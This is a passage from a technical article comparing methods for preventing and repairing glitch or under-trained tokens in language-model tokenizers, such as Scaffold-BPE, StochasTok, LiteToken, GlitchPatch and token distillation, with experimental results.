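Scaffold-BPE scored higher on every test at every model size. It also scored higher when both versions of the smallest model were trained on the same 388 gibibytes of text, so its advantage did not come only from fitting more text into 100 billion tokens.

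The gain is surprisingly large. Changing 6% of the vocabulary raised the smallest model's average about as much as tripling its training with ordinary BPE, which brought the average only to 52.3. The new entries were on average 76% more frequent than the scaffold tokens they replaced, so the scaffold tokens had still appeared more than half as often and were not, on average, severely under-trained. The results appear to rest on one training run per model and tokenizer, so an independent replication would be valuable.

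**Pruned BPE.** Shao's method, published in August 2026, waits until ordinary BPE has finished before deciding which tokens to hide:

1. Train ordinary BPE until the vocabulary reaches its target size, and save the result.
2. Set a minimum count. Shao used 20%, 30% or 40% of the count of the last pair merged.
3. Encode the tokenizer's training text and count how often each learned token comes out.
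4. Continue merging until enough tokens reach the minimum to fill the vocabulary.
5. Count again, then go through the tokens in the order BPE created them. Hide those below the minimum and give the others a place. When the vocabulary is full, discard the remaining candidates.
6. To encode new text, apply all the retained merges, including those that build hidden tokens. If a hidden token is left over, split it into the two tokens that formed it, and repeat until no hidden token remains.

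The tokenizer can therefore still use "vironment" to build "environment", but the model never receives "vironment" by itself. This approach guarantees that each learned token in the finished vocabulary occurs a minimum number of times in the tokenizer's text. If the last merged pair occurs 1,000 times in a 10-gigabyte sample and the minimum is 40% of that count, every learned token occurs at least 400 times in the sample. In 10 terabytes of similar text, each should occur at least about 400,000 times.

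At the 40% setting, Pruned BPE shortened the tokenizer's training text by 0.27% to 0.36%. It shortened text from Shao's other collection by 0.22% to 0.32%. For comparison, adding 2,000 entries to an ordinary vocabulary shortened the text by 1.5% to 3.8%.

Shao also encoded text without the merge rules, using a program that finds the fewest possible tokens for any given vocabulary. Pruned BPE still needed 0.23% to 0.31% fewer tokens, so most of its advantage comes from the choice of vocabulary entries. Shao did not train a language model, so the experiments do not show whether the method improves a model's answers or prevents failures on rare tokens.

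All three methods need a modified encoder, which is an obstacle for developers who rely on standard software. They also all miss a username that is frequent in the tokenizer's training text but never appears in the model's. Shao's method would catch it if the developer made the final count on the model's training text instead.

### Does removing rare entries help?

Trimming is simpler and has a longer history. The developer counts how often each token appears in the encoded training text, then splits every token below a chosen count into its components, without adding new tokens to replace those removed. This removes rare tokens regardless of why they are rare, so it should improve a model if residues and other rare tokens do much damage.

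Cognetta, Hiraoka and colleagues (2024), in *An Analysis of BPE Vocabulary Trimming in Neural Machine Translation*, found no consistent improvement from trimming. Their best German–English model had 6,000 vocabulary entries per language and scored 34.05 BLEU before trimming. They tried 16 combinations of cut-offs between 50 and 200 occurrences. Fourteen lowered the score, by up to 0.66 points, and the best raised it by 0.07. Trimming also made the encoded text up to 15.6% longer.

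Trimming helped more when the original vocabulary was far too large. An English–French model with 40,000 entries per language improved from 41.71 to 43.46 after trimming left fewer than 10,000. But a model that started with 10,000 entries scored 43.41 without trimming, and its encoded sentences were shorter. In most of the direct comparisons, a small vocabulary also did better than a larger one trimmed to the same size.

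An average score might hide an improvement on the few sentences that contain rare tokens. Cognetta and colleagues therefore scored those sentences separately, but again found no pattern. They also tried keeping rare tokens that were not part of any longer token, such as whole words, and this made no consistent difference.

These results weaken the case for removing tokens just because they are rare, but they do not directly contradict Lian and colleagues. Scaffold-BPE replaces the tokens it removes with more frequent ones, while trimming shrinks the vocabulary and lengthens sequences. Lian and colleagues also found gains of 0.45 and 0.61 BLEU points in translation.

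Translation scores can also miss glitch tokens, because a model may fail completely on a fragment that appears in none of the test sentences. None of these studies used the copying prompts that Land and Bartolo use to confirm a failure, so there is better evidence that dropping residues improves vocabulary use than that it makes a model more reliable.

### Splitting words at random during training

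Alternatively, a developer can keep the fragments and make the tokenizer produce them more often during training. The best-known method, BPE-dropout, randomly skips merges while encoding the training text, so the model sometimes receives "include" as "includ" and "e".

*StochasTok* (Sims, Foster and colleagues, 2025) proposes a simpler procedure that works with any tokenizer. The procedure encodes the text as usual, then repeatedly picks a token at random and replaces it with two shorter vocabulary entries that spell the same string. If no such pair exists, it leaves the token alone. The number of attempts is the length of the text in tokens multiplied by a setting p, 0.1 by default.

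The effect on a residue can be large. Suppose "include" occurs ten million times as a single token, and four of its possible splits produce two vocabulary entries. The procedure picks about a tenth of the occurrences, and a quarter of those become "includ" and "e":

**10,000,000 × 0.1 × 1/4 = 250,000**

A fragment that would otherwise have appeared perhaps 100 times during training now appears about 250,000 times. These examples also teach the model to continue "includ" with "e", which it needs to do when a programmer stops typing there.

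Random splitting cannot help a username that is missing from the training text. If the username does occur, its token appears slightly less often in training, because random splitting splits about a tenth of the occurrences into smaller tokens.

Sims and colleagues trained models with 50 million parameters on OpenWebText and found that StochasTok did not lower scores on standard language tests. They then trained each model on word games, such as finding the longest word in a list or the word with the most copies of a letter. The StochasTok model soon reached nearly perfect accuracy, while the model with ordinary tokenization never reached high accuracy. A model trained with BPE-dropout scored between the two. StochasTok also improved the results of a model with 275 million parameters.

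The StochasTok model's output also depended less on how the tokenizer split a prompt. Given six different splits of "The chef sighed and put the", it continued with "dish on the table" five times. The ordinary model's continuations included "knife in his mouth" and fragments that made no sense. StochasTok may therefore help with misspellings and unusual punctuation, which also produce unfamiliar splits. But Sims and colleagues did not test glitch tokens, and their models were very small.

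Each split adds a token, so with p = 0.1 the same training text takes up to 10% more tokens. If the developer trains for a fixed number of tokens, the model learns from up to 9% less text.

BPE-dropout also needs the full list of merges and has to encode the text from scratch each time. Sims and colleagues object that it can produce tokens outside the vocabulary, but this applies only if the software has deleted unused intermediate tokens, and most of the tokenizers discussed so far keep them.

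The benefits of removing residues and splitting words at random partly overlap. In the English–German translation test by Lian and colleagues, adding BPE-dropout raised the score by 0.19 points with ordinary BPE but by only 0.02 with Scaffold-BPE. Much of the benefit of BPE-dropout may come from training the fragments that Scaffold-BPE removes, which would explain the difference.

### Adding text for chosen tokens

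A developer can also raise the string count by adding documents that contain the rare strings. Suppose the goal is to give 1,000 tokens 1,000 varied occurrences each. The target of 1,000 is arbitrary, since the signs of under-training fade gradually as the count rises. The total is

**1,000 tokens × 1,000 occurrences = 1,000,000 occurrences**

The developer needs a million documents if each contains one of the tokens once, or 200,000 if each contains five different ones. At 500 tokens per document, this adds 100 million to 500 million tokens, which is at most 0.005% of a training run of 10 trillion. The extra computation is therefore trivial, and the hard part is finding or writing the documents.

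The calculation assumes that the tokenizer encodes every occurrence as the intended token. The invented username " Velorubix" has an emission share of 90%, so about 1,110 occurrences of the string would produce 1,000 of the token. The fragment " umbrel" has a share of 0.0005%, so the same result would take 200 million occurrences. Adding ordinary text is impractical for most merge residues. A developer could write misspelled or unfinished words that force the tokenizer to emit the fragment, but random splitting produces such fragments automatically.

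A thousand copies of one sentence would raise a string's count in the training data as much as a thousand different sentences containing it, but the model would probably learn much less from the copies. A model can learn that a string follows itself from a list that repeats it, or learn one fact from a template such as "X is the name of a forum user", but neither shows how people use the string elsewhere.

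Two earlier cases, though not controlled experiments, also suggest that a model learns only a narrow use of a token it has seen in a narrow range of contexts. GPT-3 could not repeat strings of "ÃÂ", although similar strings occur thousands of times on one website. DeepSeek-V3 linked the Cebuano word for "moderate" with temperature.

Another language model could write more varied documents if it handles the word correctly. A model with a different tokenizer may well do so, as Claude 4 did with Chinese phrases that OpenAI's models misinterpreted. But for real words in small languages, documents written by people are better, because they also contain thousands of other rare words and show how people use them.

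An obscure username is a poor candidate for synthetic training text. If nobody knows anything about the user, a writer can only show the model how to copy the name, or else invent facts about its owner. Most applications only need the model to copy the name. It could do that without synthetic text if the vocabulary had no separate token for the username, because the name would then be split into common tokens, which models copy well.

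### Weight decay and vocabulary size

Weight decay affects how much of its training a rare token keeps, but not the string count or the emission share. Exempting the embeddings from decay stops a token's row from shrinking between the token's appearances, which prevents the near-zero rows that can disrupt later training.

With the exemption, the row of a token that never appears in training keeps its random initial values instead of shrinking toward zero, so the developer loses the clearest sign that the token is untrained. It is unclear how the exemption affects failures on rare tokens.

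A smaller vocabulary can improve both quantities, because it has fewer rare late merges and leaves more fragments in use. Whether this helps overall depends on the amount of training text. In the English–German tests by Chizhov and colleagues, ordinary BPE scored 31.1 with 16,384 vocabulary entries, 30.9 with 32,768 and 28.5 with 65,536. They attribute the drop to having too little text for so many entries.

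Lian and colleagues saw no such drop in language models with 468 million parameters trained on 100 billion tokens. With ordinary BPE, the average score on the seven reasoning tests was 50.8 with a vocabulary of 32,000 entries and 51.4 with either 64,000 or 128,000. A developer with plenty of text therefore has little reason to choose a small vocabulary only to avoid rare tokens, especially since a smaller one makes inputs longer.

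### Measures compared

For measures that change the vocabulary, the second column shows which quantity is higher for the new entries than for those they replace.

| Measure | Quantity improved | Evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample the tokenizer's text from the final training text | String count | Existing models that also differ in other ways | Encoding the text again; fewer entries for small languages |
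| Use identical preprocessing | String count | Individual cases | Maintaining it for users' input |
| Cap each document's contribution | String count | A related experiment with program code | Tracking documents; possibly longer encodings |
| Re-encode entries, count tokens, inspect a trial run | Neither | Found errors in several published models | A small training run |
| Scaffold-BPE | Emission share | Better scores in models up to 6.7 billion parameters | Modified encoder |
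| Picky BPE | Emission share | About equal translation quality | Modified encoder |
| Pruned BPE | Emission share | Shorter encodings; no language model trained | Modified encoder |
| Trim rare entries | Either | No consistent gain in translation | Longer encodings |
| Split words at random | Emission share | Better at word games in small models | Up to 10% more tokens at p = 0.1 |
| Add varied text | String count | Indirect | Up to a million documents for 1,000 tokens |
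| Exempt embeddings from weight decay | Neither | Prevents near-zero rows; effect on answers unclear | Loss of a warning sign |
| Choose a smaller vocabulary | Both | Helps in translation when text is scarce | Longer encodings |

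## Can troublesome tokens be taken out of a trained model?

A developer can stop a trained model from receiving a bad token, but this is harder than leaving the token out before training. The weights are now fixed, so the model receives the same text as a sequence of other tokens that rarely or never appeared in that order during training. The tokenizer may also build a good token from the bad one. Qwen3.8-27B fails on "rastructure", but its tokenizer needs that fragment to build "Infrastructure", which the model handles correctly.

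### Deleting merge rules

The most direct approach is to delete the merge rule that creates each failing token, so that the tokenizer leaves the token's two parts separate. In October 2026, Tang and colleagues did this for all the failing tokens at once in two models, then encoded every vocabulary entry again and reran their repetition, spelling and length tests.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3.8-27B |
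|---|---|---|
| Failing tokens fixed | 36.8% (about 8,100) | 40.7% (about 12,000) |
| Sound tokens broken | 9.7% (about 10,300) | 6.5% (about 14,200) |
| Share of vocabulary failing before | 17.2% | 11.9% |
| Share of vocabulary failing afterwards | 18.9% | 12.7% |

Working tokens outnumber failing ones by about five to one in Llama and seven to one in Qwen, so even a low regression rate among them causes more failures than the removals fix. For example, after "rastructure" was removed, the tokenizer split "infrastructure" into three tokens and the model failed on it.

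Deleting the rules for the parts as well did not reliably help. Llama's fix rate fell to 33.1% at the second level and rose to 37.8% at the third, while Qwen's rose to 44.2% and then fell to 38.6%. The damage to tokens that already worked grew at every level in both models. Some of the changes in both directions may be due to chance, because the tests use one wording per task and any edit to the input can change a borderline answer.

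A developer who removes many entries can also break working tokens without noticing. In *The Vocabulary Tax*, Singkul (2026) studied vocabularies trimmed to save memory by keeping only the tokens that occur in a sample of the user's text. The usual check counts how many tokens in new text have lost their embedding rows. It misses tokens that still have a row but that the tokenizer can no longer produce, because the trim removed one of the two tokens that form them.

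Across 22 languages and four tokenizers, a median of 828 kept entries became unreachable in this way. The share of new text that the trimmed tokenizers split differently from the originals was 1.9 times what the usual check suggested. For German text with the Qwen tokenizer, the check gave 2.4%, but the true figure was 7.1%.

Singkul's remedy, merge closure, also keeps both components of every kept token, their components, and so on. This keeps a median of 5.9% more entries and brings the true figure down to roughly what the check predicts. But it protects "Infrastructure" by keeping "rastructure", so it prevents new failures but doesn't remove the old one.

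### How a model reads an unfamiliar split

Removing a token works only if the model can handle splits that its tokenizer would not normally produce. Models do this surprisingly well in English. *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) randomly split the prompts of 20 benchmarks into shorter tokens. On average, Qwen2.5 7B kept 93.4% of its normal performance, Llama 3.1 8B kept 87.7% and OLMo 2 7B kept 73.1%. When the prompts were split into single characters, these figures fell to 90.8%, 79.4% and 62.0%.

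Models acquire this tolerance during instruction tuning, when developers train them on requests paired with answers. Before that stage, models given a prompt as single characters produced text such as "I aam glade tio hear", though they still understood at least part of the prompt. The untuned Llama 3.1 8B repeated oddly split words correctly 90.8% of the time, nearly as often as the tuned version (92.0%). But both versions did little better than chance at telling a correctly spelled word in an unusual split from a real misspelling.

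Zheng and colleagues therefore think that models treat unusual splits as spelling mistakes. An untuned model continues a text in the same style, mistakes included, while a tuned model has learned to answer fluently however the request is written. When the researchers tuned a model without the markers that separate the request from the answer, it did not become tolerant of unusual splits, which supports this explanation.

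Splitting tokens into single characters makes some tasks easier. Llama 3.1 8B counted letters correctly in 73.5% of cases with single characters, compared with 66.5% with normal tokens. So a token that passes a spelling or length test after a split may pass because the model now receives its letters one by one, even if its old embedding was not bad.

The tolerance is weaker in many other languages. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, tested 27 languages on six tasks. With random splits, Llama 3.1 8B lost an average of 23.8% of its normal score, Qwen3 8B lost 11.4%, and Gemma 3 12B lost 9.9%. Scores tended to fall more in languages that normally need more tokens per word.

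Random splits also make the text much longer, so Ghosh and Jyothi repeated one test, a set of multiple-choice science questions, with splits that added no more than 5% to the number of tokens. This is closer to what happens when a developer removes a few tokens. The table shows the percentage of correct answers:

| Language | Normal tokens | Different split, similar length |
|---|---|---|
| English | 88.0 | 87.9 |
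| Chinese | 86.9 | 86.7 |
| German | 83.0 | 81.5 |
| Arabic | 78.3 | 73.0 |
| Hungarian | 78.9 | 71.1 |
| Basque | 45.6 | 41.1 |

A repair that looks harmless in English tests may therefore make the model worse in Hungarian or Arabic, and most tests of the methods below use English.

### Splitting only the leftover fragments

LiteToken, the method of Sun and colleagues, avoids the problem with "Infrastructure" by leaving the merge rules in place. The original tokenizer first encodes the text as usual, so a residue can still help build longer tokens. LiteToken then looks for residues in the result, using the ratio and entropy criteria described earlier. It splits each one into the tokens that formed it, and repeats this until no residue remains. Finally, it merges the pieces again using only tokens that are not residues.

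| Step | Tokens for " corruptions" |
|---|---|
| Original encoding | " cor" · "ruptions" |
| Split the residue "ruptions" | " cor" · "ru" · "ption" · "s" |
| Merge again | " corruption" · "s" |

The result has the same number of tokens as before but follows the word's structure. The splitting step resembles the trimming that Cognetta and colleagues tested in translation, except that they trimmed before training the model. A model that uses LiteToken is not trained on the new splits.

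The encoded text usually becomes slightly longer. Among web sentences that contained at least one residue, the average length with Qwen's tokenizer rose from 171.2 to 173.8 tokens, or 1.5%. In a sample from scientific papers and Wikipedia, it rose by 2.4% with Qwen's tokenizer and 4.5% with Llama 3.1's. Sentences without residues do not change.

LiteToken's main robustness test uses the altered HotpotQA questions described earlier. LiteToken reduced the drop in score caused by the alterations from 1.78 to 0.82 points for Qwen3-8B and from 0.98 to 0.29 points for Qwen3-32B.

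These figures overstate the benefit, because LiteToken also lowered Qwen3-8B's score on the unaltered questions, from 81.44 to 80.98. A lower starting score accounts for nearly half of the apparent improvement for Qwen3-8B and about three-quarters for the 32-billion-parameter model.

Nearly all the scores on the standard benchmarks also fell slightly. Qwen3-8B dropped from 93.71% to 93.56% on the GSM8K mathematics problems and from 78.35% to 78.21% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The largest drop was 1.1 points, for the smallest model on the SQuAD reading test. The models had probably learned to use many of the residues, so the replacement splits are slightly worse for ordinary text.

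A developer who deletes the residues' rows must also stop the model from generating the residues. LiteToken does this by removing them from the list of possible next tokens. It does not merge pieces again during generation, because that would change tokens the model has already produced and invalidate the computations stored for them.

LiteToken cannot remove a token like the username " SolidGoldMagikarp". If the username is not part of any longer token, its ratio is 1, the highest possible, so LiteToken treats it as an ordinary token no matter how rarely the string occurs.

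### Removing tokens that build no others

*Teaching Old Tokenizers New Words* (December 2025) describes leaf-based pruning, which removes only leaves, meaning tokens that no merge rule uses to build another token. The procedure counts how often each token occurs in a sample of text, removes the least frequent leaf, and checks the two tokens that formed it. If either is no longer used to build another token, it becomes a leaf and can be removed in turn. The procedure never removes basic units, such as single bytes.

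In the earlier example of a file that repeats "Qzvmarker", the whole string would be a leaf. Once the procedure removes it, the fragments made only for that string become leaves, so pruning can remove the whole chain. But pruning cannot remove "rastructure" while "Infrastructure" stays in the vocabulary.

The order of removal matters. The researchers replaced 32,000 entries in Llama 3's vocabulary with Estonian tokens. Removing entries by frequency alone left 2,309 entries unreachable, while leaf-based pruning left none. In another test, they removed 80,000 of Llama 3.1 8B's roughly 128,000 entries without a noticeable loss on Estonian and English tasks, though translation was more sensitive.

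That work was meant to adapt and shrink models, so its tests do not measure how many glitch tokens disappear. Frequency in a sample is also only a rough guide to what a model has learned. *From Where Words Come* instead ranked the leaves in code tokenizers by signs of under-training in their embeddings. Removing the first several thousand did not lengthen the encoded text in any programming language. This suggests that a developer can discard the leaves that look most under-trained with little harm, although the test again covered the tokenizer, not the model's answers.

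Deep pruning has a price for text outside the sample. When Singkul trimmed five tokenizers to the Thai and Latin scripts, they could still encode other scripts, but needed up to 7.2 times as many tokens. Even within one language, a small sample misses useful tokens. If N is the number of tokens in the sample and N₁ is the number of different tokens that occur in it exactly once, then

**share of new text split differently ≈ N₁ / N**

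If 1,000 different tokens occur once each in a sample of 100,000 tokens, the trimmed tokenizer will split about 1% of new text differently from the original. Estimates made this way closely matched the measured shares in 300 tests with merge closure. Singkul estimates that a developer needs about 4,000 lines of Thai but 191,000 lines of English web text to keep the share below 1%.

Singkul also found that six small models needed about 2.5% more bits to predict each character for every additional 1% of text that was split differently. The removed tokens were mostly useful ones that the sample happened to miss, so removing a few hundred bad ones should have a much smaller effect.

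### Replacing individual tokens

GlitchPatch, a method by Tang and colleagues, leaves the tokenizer and the model unchanged. After the tokenizer encodes the text, a separate program looks up each token number in a table of known glitch tokens and replaces any match with the numbers of other tokens that spell the same string. The program replaces "rastructure" when it appears as its own token, but leaves "Infrastructure" whole because its single token is not in the table.

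To build the table, the developer first finds every way to spell a failing string with tokens that passed the tests. The search builds a graph whose nodes are the positions between bytes, and it links two positions if a token that passed covers the bytes between them. Any path from the start of the string to the end is a possible replacement. Many of these paths never occur in the merge history. On Qwen3.8-27B, the fix rate drops from 87.5% to 73.8% if the search uses only tokens from that history.

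Testing every route would take too long, so GlitchPatch first ranks them with a cheap score. The score adds up how often the model fails on each token in the route, half of how often it fails on each neighbouring pair, and a small charge for length. The best eight go through a fuller test in complete prompts. A candidate must first pass one repetition, one spelling and one length prompt. GlitchPatch then compares the survivors on 12 further prompts:

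**utility = fixed / 12 − 2 × (broken / passed before) − 0.02 × (added tokens / 8)**

Here "fixed" is the number of prompts that fail with the original token but pass with the replacement, and "broken" is the number that pass with the original but fail with the replacement.

Suppose the original token passes four of the 12 prompts. A three-token replacement fixes seven and breaks one, so its utility is 7/12 − 2 × 1/4 − 0.005, or about 0.08. A two-token replacement fixes five and breaks none, so its utility is 5/12 − 0.0025, or about 0.41. GlitchPatch selects the second, even though the first would pass ten prompts and the second only nine, because it weights new errors more heavily than fixes.

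The winning candidate needs a utility above 0.05 and must then pass four new prompts. If it fails any of them, GlitchPatch keeps the original token and doesn't try the runner-up, which reduces the risk of accepting a candidate that scored well by chance.

Across ten models, GlitchPatch fixed an average of 85.10% of failing tokens and cut the share of the vocabulary that fails from 14.88% to 2.27%. When repetition was the only test, it fixed 82.24%, so the result does not depend on splits making letters easier to count. Replacing each failing token with its two components, without a search, fixed only 38% to 44% in three of the models. The best of three methods that alter the model's internals fixed an average of 70.73%.

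No sound token regressed, but the design guarantees this because the table contains only failing tokens and the model receives every sound token exactly as before. A replacement could still affect how the model processes the surrounding text. Tang and colleagues tested this in three models by asking about the words next to a repaired token, and accuracy changed by at most 0.2 percentage points.

The improvement carries over to the three practical tasks mentioned at the start, which were not part of the search. The table shows average accuracy across the five models:

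| Task | Original | With GlitchPatch |
|---|---|---|
| Answer a question about an entity | 43.7% | 69.3% |
| Copy a sentence | 39.5% | 65.7% |
| Use the string as an identifier in code | 52.6% | 68.3% |

About a third of the answers are still wrong. Some of these errors may not be caused by the glitch token, since a model can also make mistakes when it copies a sentence of ordinary words. Running the same tasks with ordinary tokens would show how much improvement is still possible.

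In Qwen3.8-27B, 5% of the failing tokens have no alternative made of sound tokens. Most of these are short basic units or single bytes. For another 5.6%, the best candidate had too little utility. GlitchPatch also skips any token that fails all 12 comparison prompts, because the formula would otherwise divide by zero. These are some of the worst tokens, but they make up only about 0.1% of the failures.

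Building the table took between 0.36 and 2.08 hours on eight A100 processors, and using it slowed the models by less than 0.1% on average. The table works only for one version of one model, so the developer has to rebuild it after further training. It changes only what the model reads, so the model can still fail when it has to write a bad token. People who send text to a model through a company's website usually cannot change the token numbers themselves.

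### Screening or rewriting the input

Someone without access to the token numbers can screen the input text instead. An application can reject inputs that contain a known glitch token, warn the user, or rewrite the string. This doesn't require knowing why a token fails, but no published study appears to measure how well it works.

A filter that searches the text for glitch tokens would have the same problem as deleting merge rules. It would block every mention of "Infrastructure" because the word contains "rastructure". The filter should instead run the model's tokenizer on the text and check the resulting tokens.

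A filter with a long list of glitch tokens would still reject many harmless requests. Under Tang and colleagues' broad definition, 7.6% of the programming tasks in HumanEval contain a glitch token, so the filter would reject them. Yet the models solved 69% of the HumanEval tasks containing a glitch token that has a replacement in GlitchPatch's table. A filter limited to tokens that fail Land and Bartolo's stricter test would reject far fewer requests but let milder failures through.

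Filtering out troublesome tokens creates problems for people who have a good reason to use them. A filter that blocks "kasarangang" would reject a common Cebuano word, and someone whose username is a glitch token might be unable to get help with their account. A warning is less disruptive, but most users would not know what to do about it.

Rewriting the string helps in some cases. Changing "fortawesome" to "fort awesome" led the model to describe the right icon library, but the space makes the package name wrong, so the same change could break a program. Changing any character in a password, a database key or an exact quotation is unsafe. If the model only has to pass a username along, the application can replace the name with a placeholder such as "User A" and restore it in the answer. This fails if the user asks how to spell the name or what it means.

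### Missing knowledge

None of these methods adds to what the model has learned. A different split helps with "fortawesome" because the model has already learned about the icon library from other spellings. With the invented username " Velorubix", a different split would only help the model copy the name.

The entity questions in the GlitchPatch tests do not show how often splitting a token recovers real knowledge. Another model judged only whether each answer was factually relevant to the named entity, which is a looser standard than correctness. The results also do not separate names that often appear in other forms in the training text from names that hardly appear in it at all.

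Removing the token for a word that is merely uncommon could discard knowledge. DeepSeek-V3 had learned a little about "kasarangang", enough to connect it with temperature. If its tokenizer nearly always encoded the word as a single token, the model learned most of what it knows about the word through that token's embedding and has hardly ever seen the word as shorter pieces. After a split, it might copy the word more reliably but understand it less. Before removing such a token, a developer should therefore test both how well the model repeats the word and how well it understands it, and keep the token if it gives better answers than the shorter pieces.

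## Can a trained model be taught its rare tokens?

After the main training run, a developer can give a model more examples of a rare token by training it further on text that contains the token. The tokenizer and its vocabulary stay the same, so words are split as before. As with text added before training, the extra text only helps if the tokenizer produces that exact token from it. Ordinary text seldom yields the token if it is a merge residue, an intermediate piece left over from building longer tokens.

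The two simplest fixes change what the model computes from a failing token without further training.

### Correcting activations

*GlitchProber* can repair glitch tokens as well as detect them. It records how neurons in the MLPs respond to a sample of sound tokens and picks out two groups. Neurons in the first group have an activation above 1 for more than 99% of the sample, while those in the second never exceed 1. When a listed glitch token appears, the program adjusts both groups:

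**usually active neuron: new activation = old activation + β**

**always quiet neuron: new activation = old activation / α**

It calculates β and α from the average differences between normal and glitch tokens. In the chat version of Llama 2 7B, it makes these changes in layers 19 to 28 of 32, because changes closer to the output worked less well.

β and α are the same for every glitch token in a model, so the correction contains no information about any particular string. It can make the activations look more normal, but it can't supply the identity of the token. It should therefore help only where the model already has a usable signal. In the original tests on five models, 50.06% of the failing tokens passed a repetition test after the correction. With fixed values for β and α instead of calculated ones, 36.79% passed.

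### Rewriting embeddings

GlitchEdit changes the token's embedding, again without training. Tang, Qi and colleagues introduced it in *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel* (2026), and some of them later developed GlitchPatch. The version compared with GlitchPatch mixes the failing token's embedding with those of one to ten neighbouring tokens that work properly. It varies the proportions in steps of 0.1 and keeps the original embedding if no mixture passes its tests.

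Replacing a rare token's embedding row with a mixture of its nearest well-trained neighbours gives the later layers the kind of vector they normally receive. But if training hardly changed the original row, those neighbours may be unrelated to the token's string. In a model with tied embeddings, the replacement also changes the token's score as a possible output.

### Training a small adapter

GlitchCleaner, the method of Fan and colleagues, trains a small set of extra weights that switch on only when the input contains a listed token. It has four steps, shown here with the numbers for Llama 2 7B Chat:

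1. **Filter the vocabulary.** Leave out control markers, tokens that cannot be turned into text, and unreachable tokens. This removes 229 of the 32,000 entries.
2. **Find the failures.** Ask the model once to repeat each remaining token, always with the same prompt. It fails on 4,743.
3. **Add the adapter.** Attach extra weights to two of the matrices in each MLP from layer 19 to layer 28.
4. **Train the adapter.** Pair the prompt from the second step with the correct answer for each failing token, and train only the extra weights on these pairs.

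The adapter uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common way of training a model cheaply. It leaves the original matrix W alone and adds the product of two narrow matrices, A and B. At the settings Fan and colleagues chose, each adapted matrix becomes

**W + λ × A × B**

The switch λ is 1 if the input contains a listed token and 0 otherwise. In Llama 2 7B, W has 4,096 × 11,008 entries, or about 45 million. A is 4,096 × 4 and B is 4 × 11,008, so they have about 60,000 entries in total. Adapting two matrices in each of ten layers therefore adds about 1.2 million weights, or 0.02% of the model.

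On the same five models that *GlitchProber* used, the repair rate ranged from 69.38% for Gemma 2B to 94.80% for Mistral 7B and averaged 86.88%. Fan and colleagues also built separate training sets for spelling and length, and repaired more than 92% of the failing tokens on each task in Llama 2.

The main experiment tests the adapter on the same tokens and prompt used in training. Reusing the tokens is reasonable, since those are the ones that need repair, but reusing the prompt is a weakness. The adapter may have learned the right reply to that one prompt without making the tokens usable elsewhere.

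### Giving a token a better starting point

GlitchCleaner leaves the faulty embedding in place and relies on the adapter to compensate in later layers, which does not always work. *Unfragmenting Nawatl NMT* (2026) describes a translation system with three added marker tokens. The researchers trained it with LoRA, which left the embedding table frozen, so the three new rows kept their random starting values. The system scored 8.91 on chrF++, a measure of overlap with human translations. Writing the same information in ordinary text, with tokens the model had already been trained on, raised the score to 51.69.

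Most research on teaching tokens to a finished model concerns new vocabulary entries like these. A token that the model hardly saw in training is nearly as untrained as a new one, so a developer could discard its old embedding row and treat it as new. The same methods should work, although the studies below tested them on added tokens, not glitch tokens.

The usual starting point is the average of the rows for the pieces into which the tokenizer would otherwise split the string:

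**new row = (row of piece 1 + … + row of piece N) / N**

*Teaching Old Tokenizers New Words* used this method for its Estonian tokens. *Grounded Token Initialization for New Vocabulary in LMs for Generative Recommendation* (2026) describes the drawbacks of two simpler methods. Starting every new token at the average of the whole vocabulary makes the new tokens indistinguishable, while starting them at random values makes them distinct but unrelated to what the model knows.

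The pieces themselves need good embeddings. *Bit-level BPE* (2025) reports an attempt to teach Llama 2 7B new tokens by copying or averaging the embedding rows of its byte tokens, many of which are under-trained. After 20,000 steps on Japanese instructions, the model still produced nothing meaningful. The paper suggests that the copied rows caused large errors early in training, which made the model forget what it knew.

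### Learning from the model's own reading

Even good pieces may have little to do with a word's meaning. *Token Distillation* (Dobler, Elliott and de Melo, 2025) gives the example of " palatable", which a tokenizer may split into " pal", "at" and "able". None of these pieces relates to food. The model builds the word's meaning in its layers, so an average of the three embeddings doesn't capture it.

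Their method instead searches for a single row that has the same effect on the model as the three pieces:

1. Collect up to 25 snippets of text that contain the word, each at most 50 tokens long.
2. Run the model on each snippet with the word split into pieces, and save the final hidden states at the positions after the word.
3. Run it again with the single token in place of the pieces.
4. Adjust only the new row to reduce the squared difference between the two sets of hidden states, and repeat.

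For 2,500 new tokens, this takes at most about three million tokens of text and under ten minutes on one H100 processor. Choosing snippets that contain the word is much more efficient than sampling text at random, because most random batches would not include it.

Dobler and colleagues added common medical words to eight models with three to eight billion parameters. They measured accuracy on medical benchmarks and also asked the models to define the words, with a larger model judging the definitions. The table shows average percentages:

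| How the model receives the word | Benchmarks | Correct definitions |
|---|---|---|
| Original pieces | 66.5 | 95.8 |
| One token, random row | 57.5 | 0.1 |
| One token, average of the pieces | 60.8 | 18.6 |
| Ordinary training of all rows | 59.8 | 33.3 |
| Ordinary training of new rows only | 63.0 | 59.4 |
| Distillation | 64.6 | 74.4 |
| Distillation with some ordinary training | 64.7 | 83.3 |

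The benchmark scores alone would be misleading. With random rows, the models could define almost none of the words but lost only nine points on the benchmarks, presumably because the rest of a question often gives enough information to choose an answer. A developer who wants to know whether a model understands a repaired token should therefore ask the model about the token directly.

After distillation, Llama 3.2 3B defined none of the words correctly. Its input and output embeddings are tied, and one of the new embedding rows grew so long that the model produced that token all the time. Adding next-token training, scaled so that it did not dominate distillation, raised the share of correct definitions to 79.5%.

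For glitch tokens, distillation has the same main limitation as retokenization, because the model learns only from its own processing of the word's pieces. Distillation could help with "fortawesome", but it could not add missing facts, and it could harm a word like "kasarangang" that the model may handle better as a single token.

### Continued pretraining

If the model lacks the knowledge, it needs new training text. The simplest approach is to fine-tune the whole model on the failing tokens, but a narrow training set can damage other abilities. *GlitchProber* reports that after Llama 2 7B Chat was trained on 3,000 requests to repeat a string, its score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell from 45.3% to 22.9%, which is no better than guessing among four answers. Its success rate on the HumanEval programming tasks fell from 12.9% to 0.9%. Fan and colleagues fully fine-tuned the same model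 on their own data, and its MMLU score fell only from 46.4% to 42.3%, so the damage depends heavily on how the developer trains the model.

Continued pretraining reduces this risk by mixing documents that contain the rare tokens with varied other text. *Teaching Old Tokenizers New Words* trained on 24 billion characters, half Estonian and half English, so that the models would learn Estonian without losing English.

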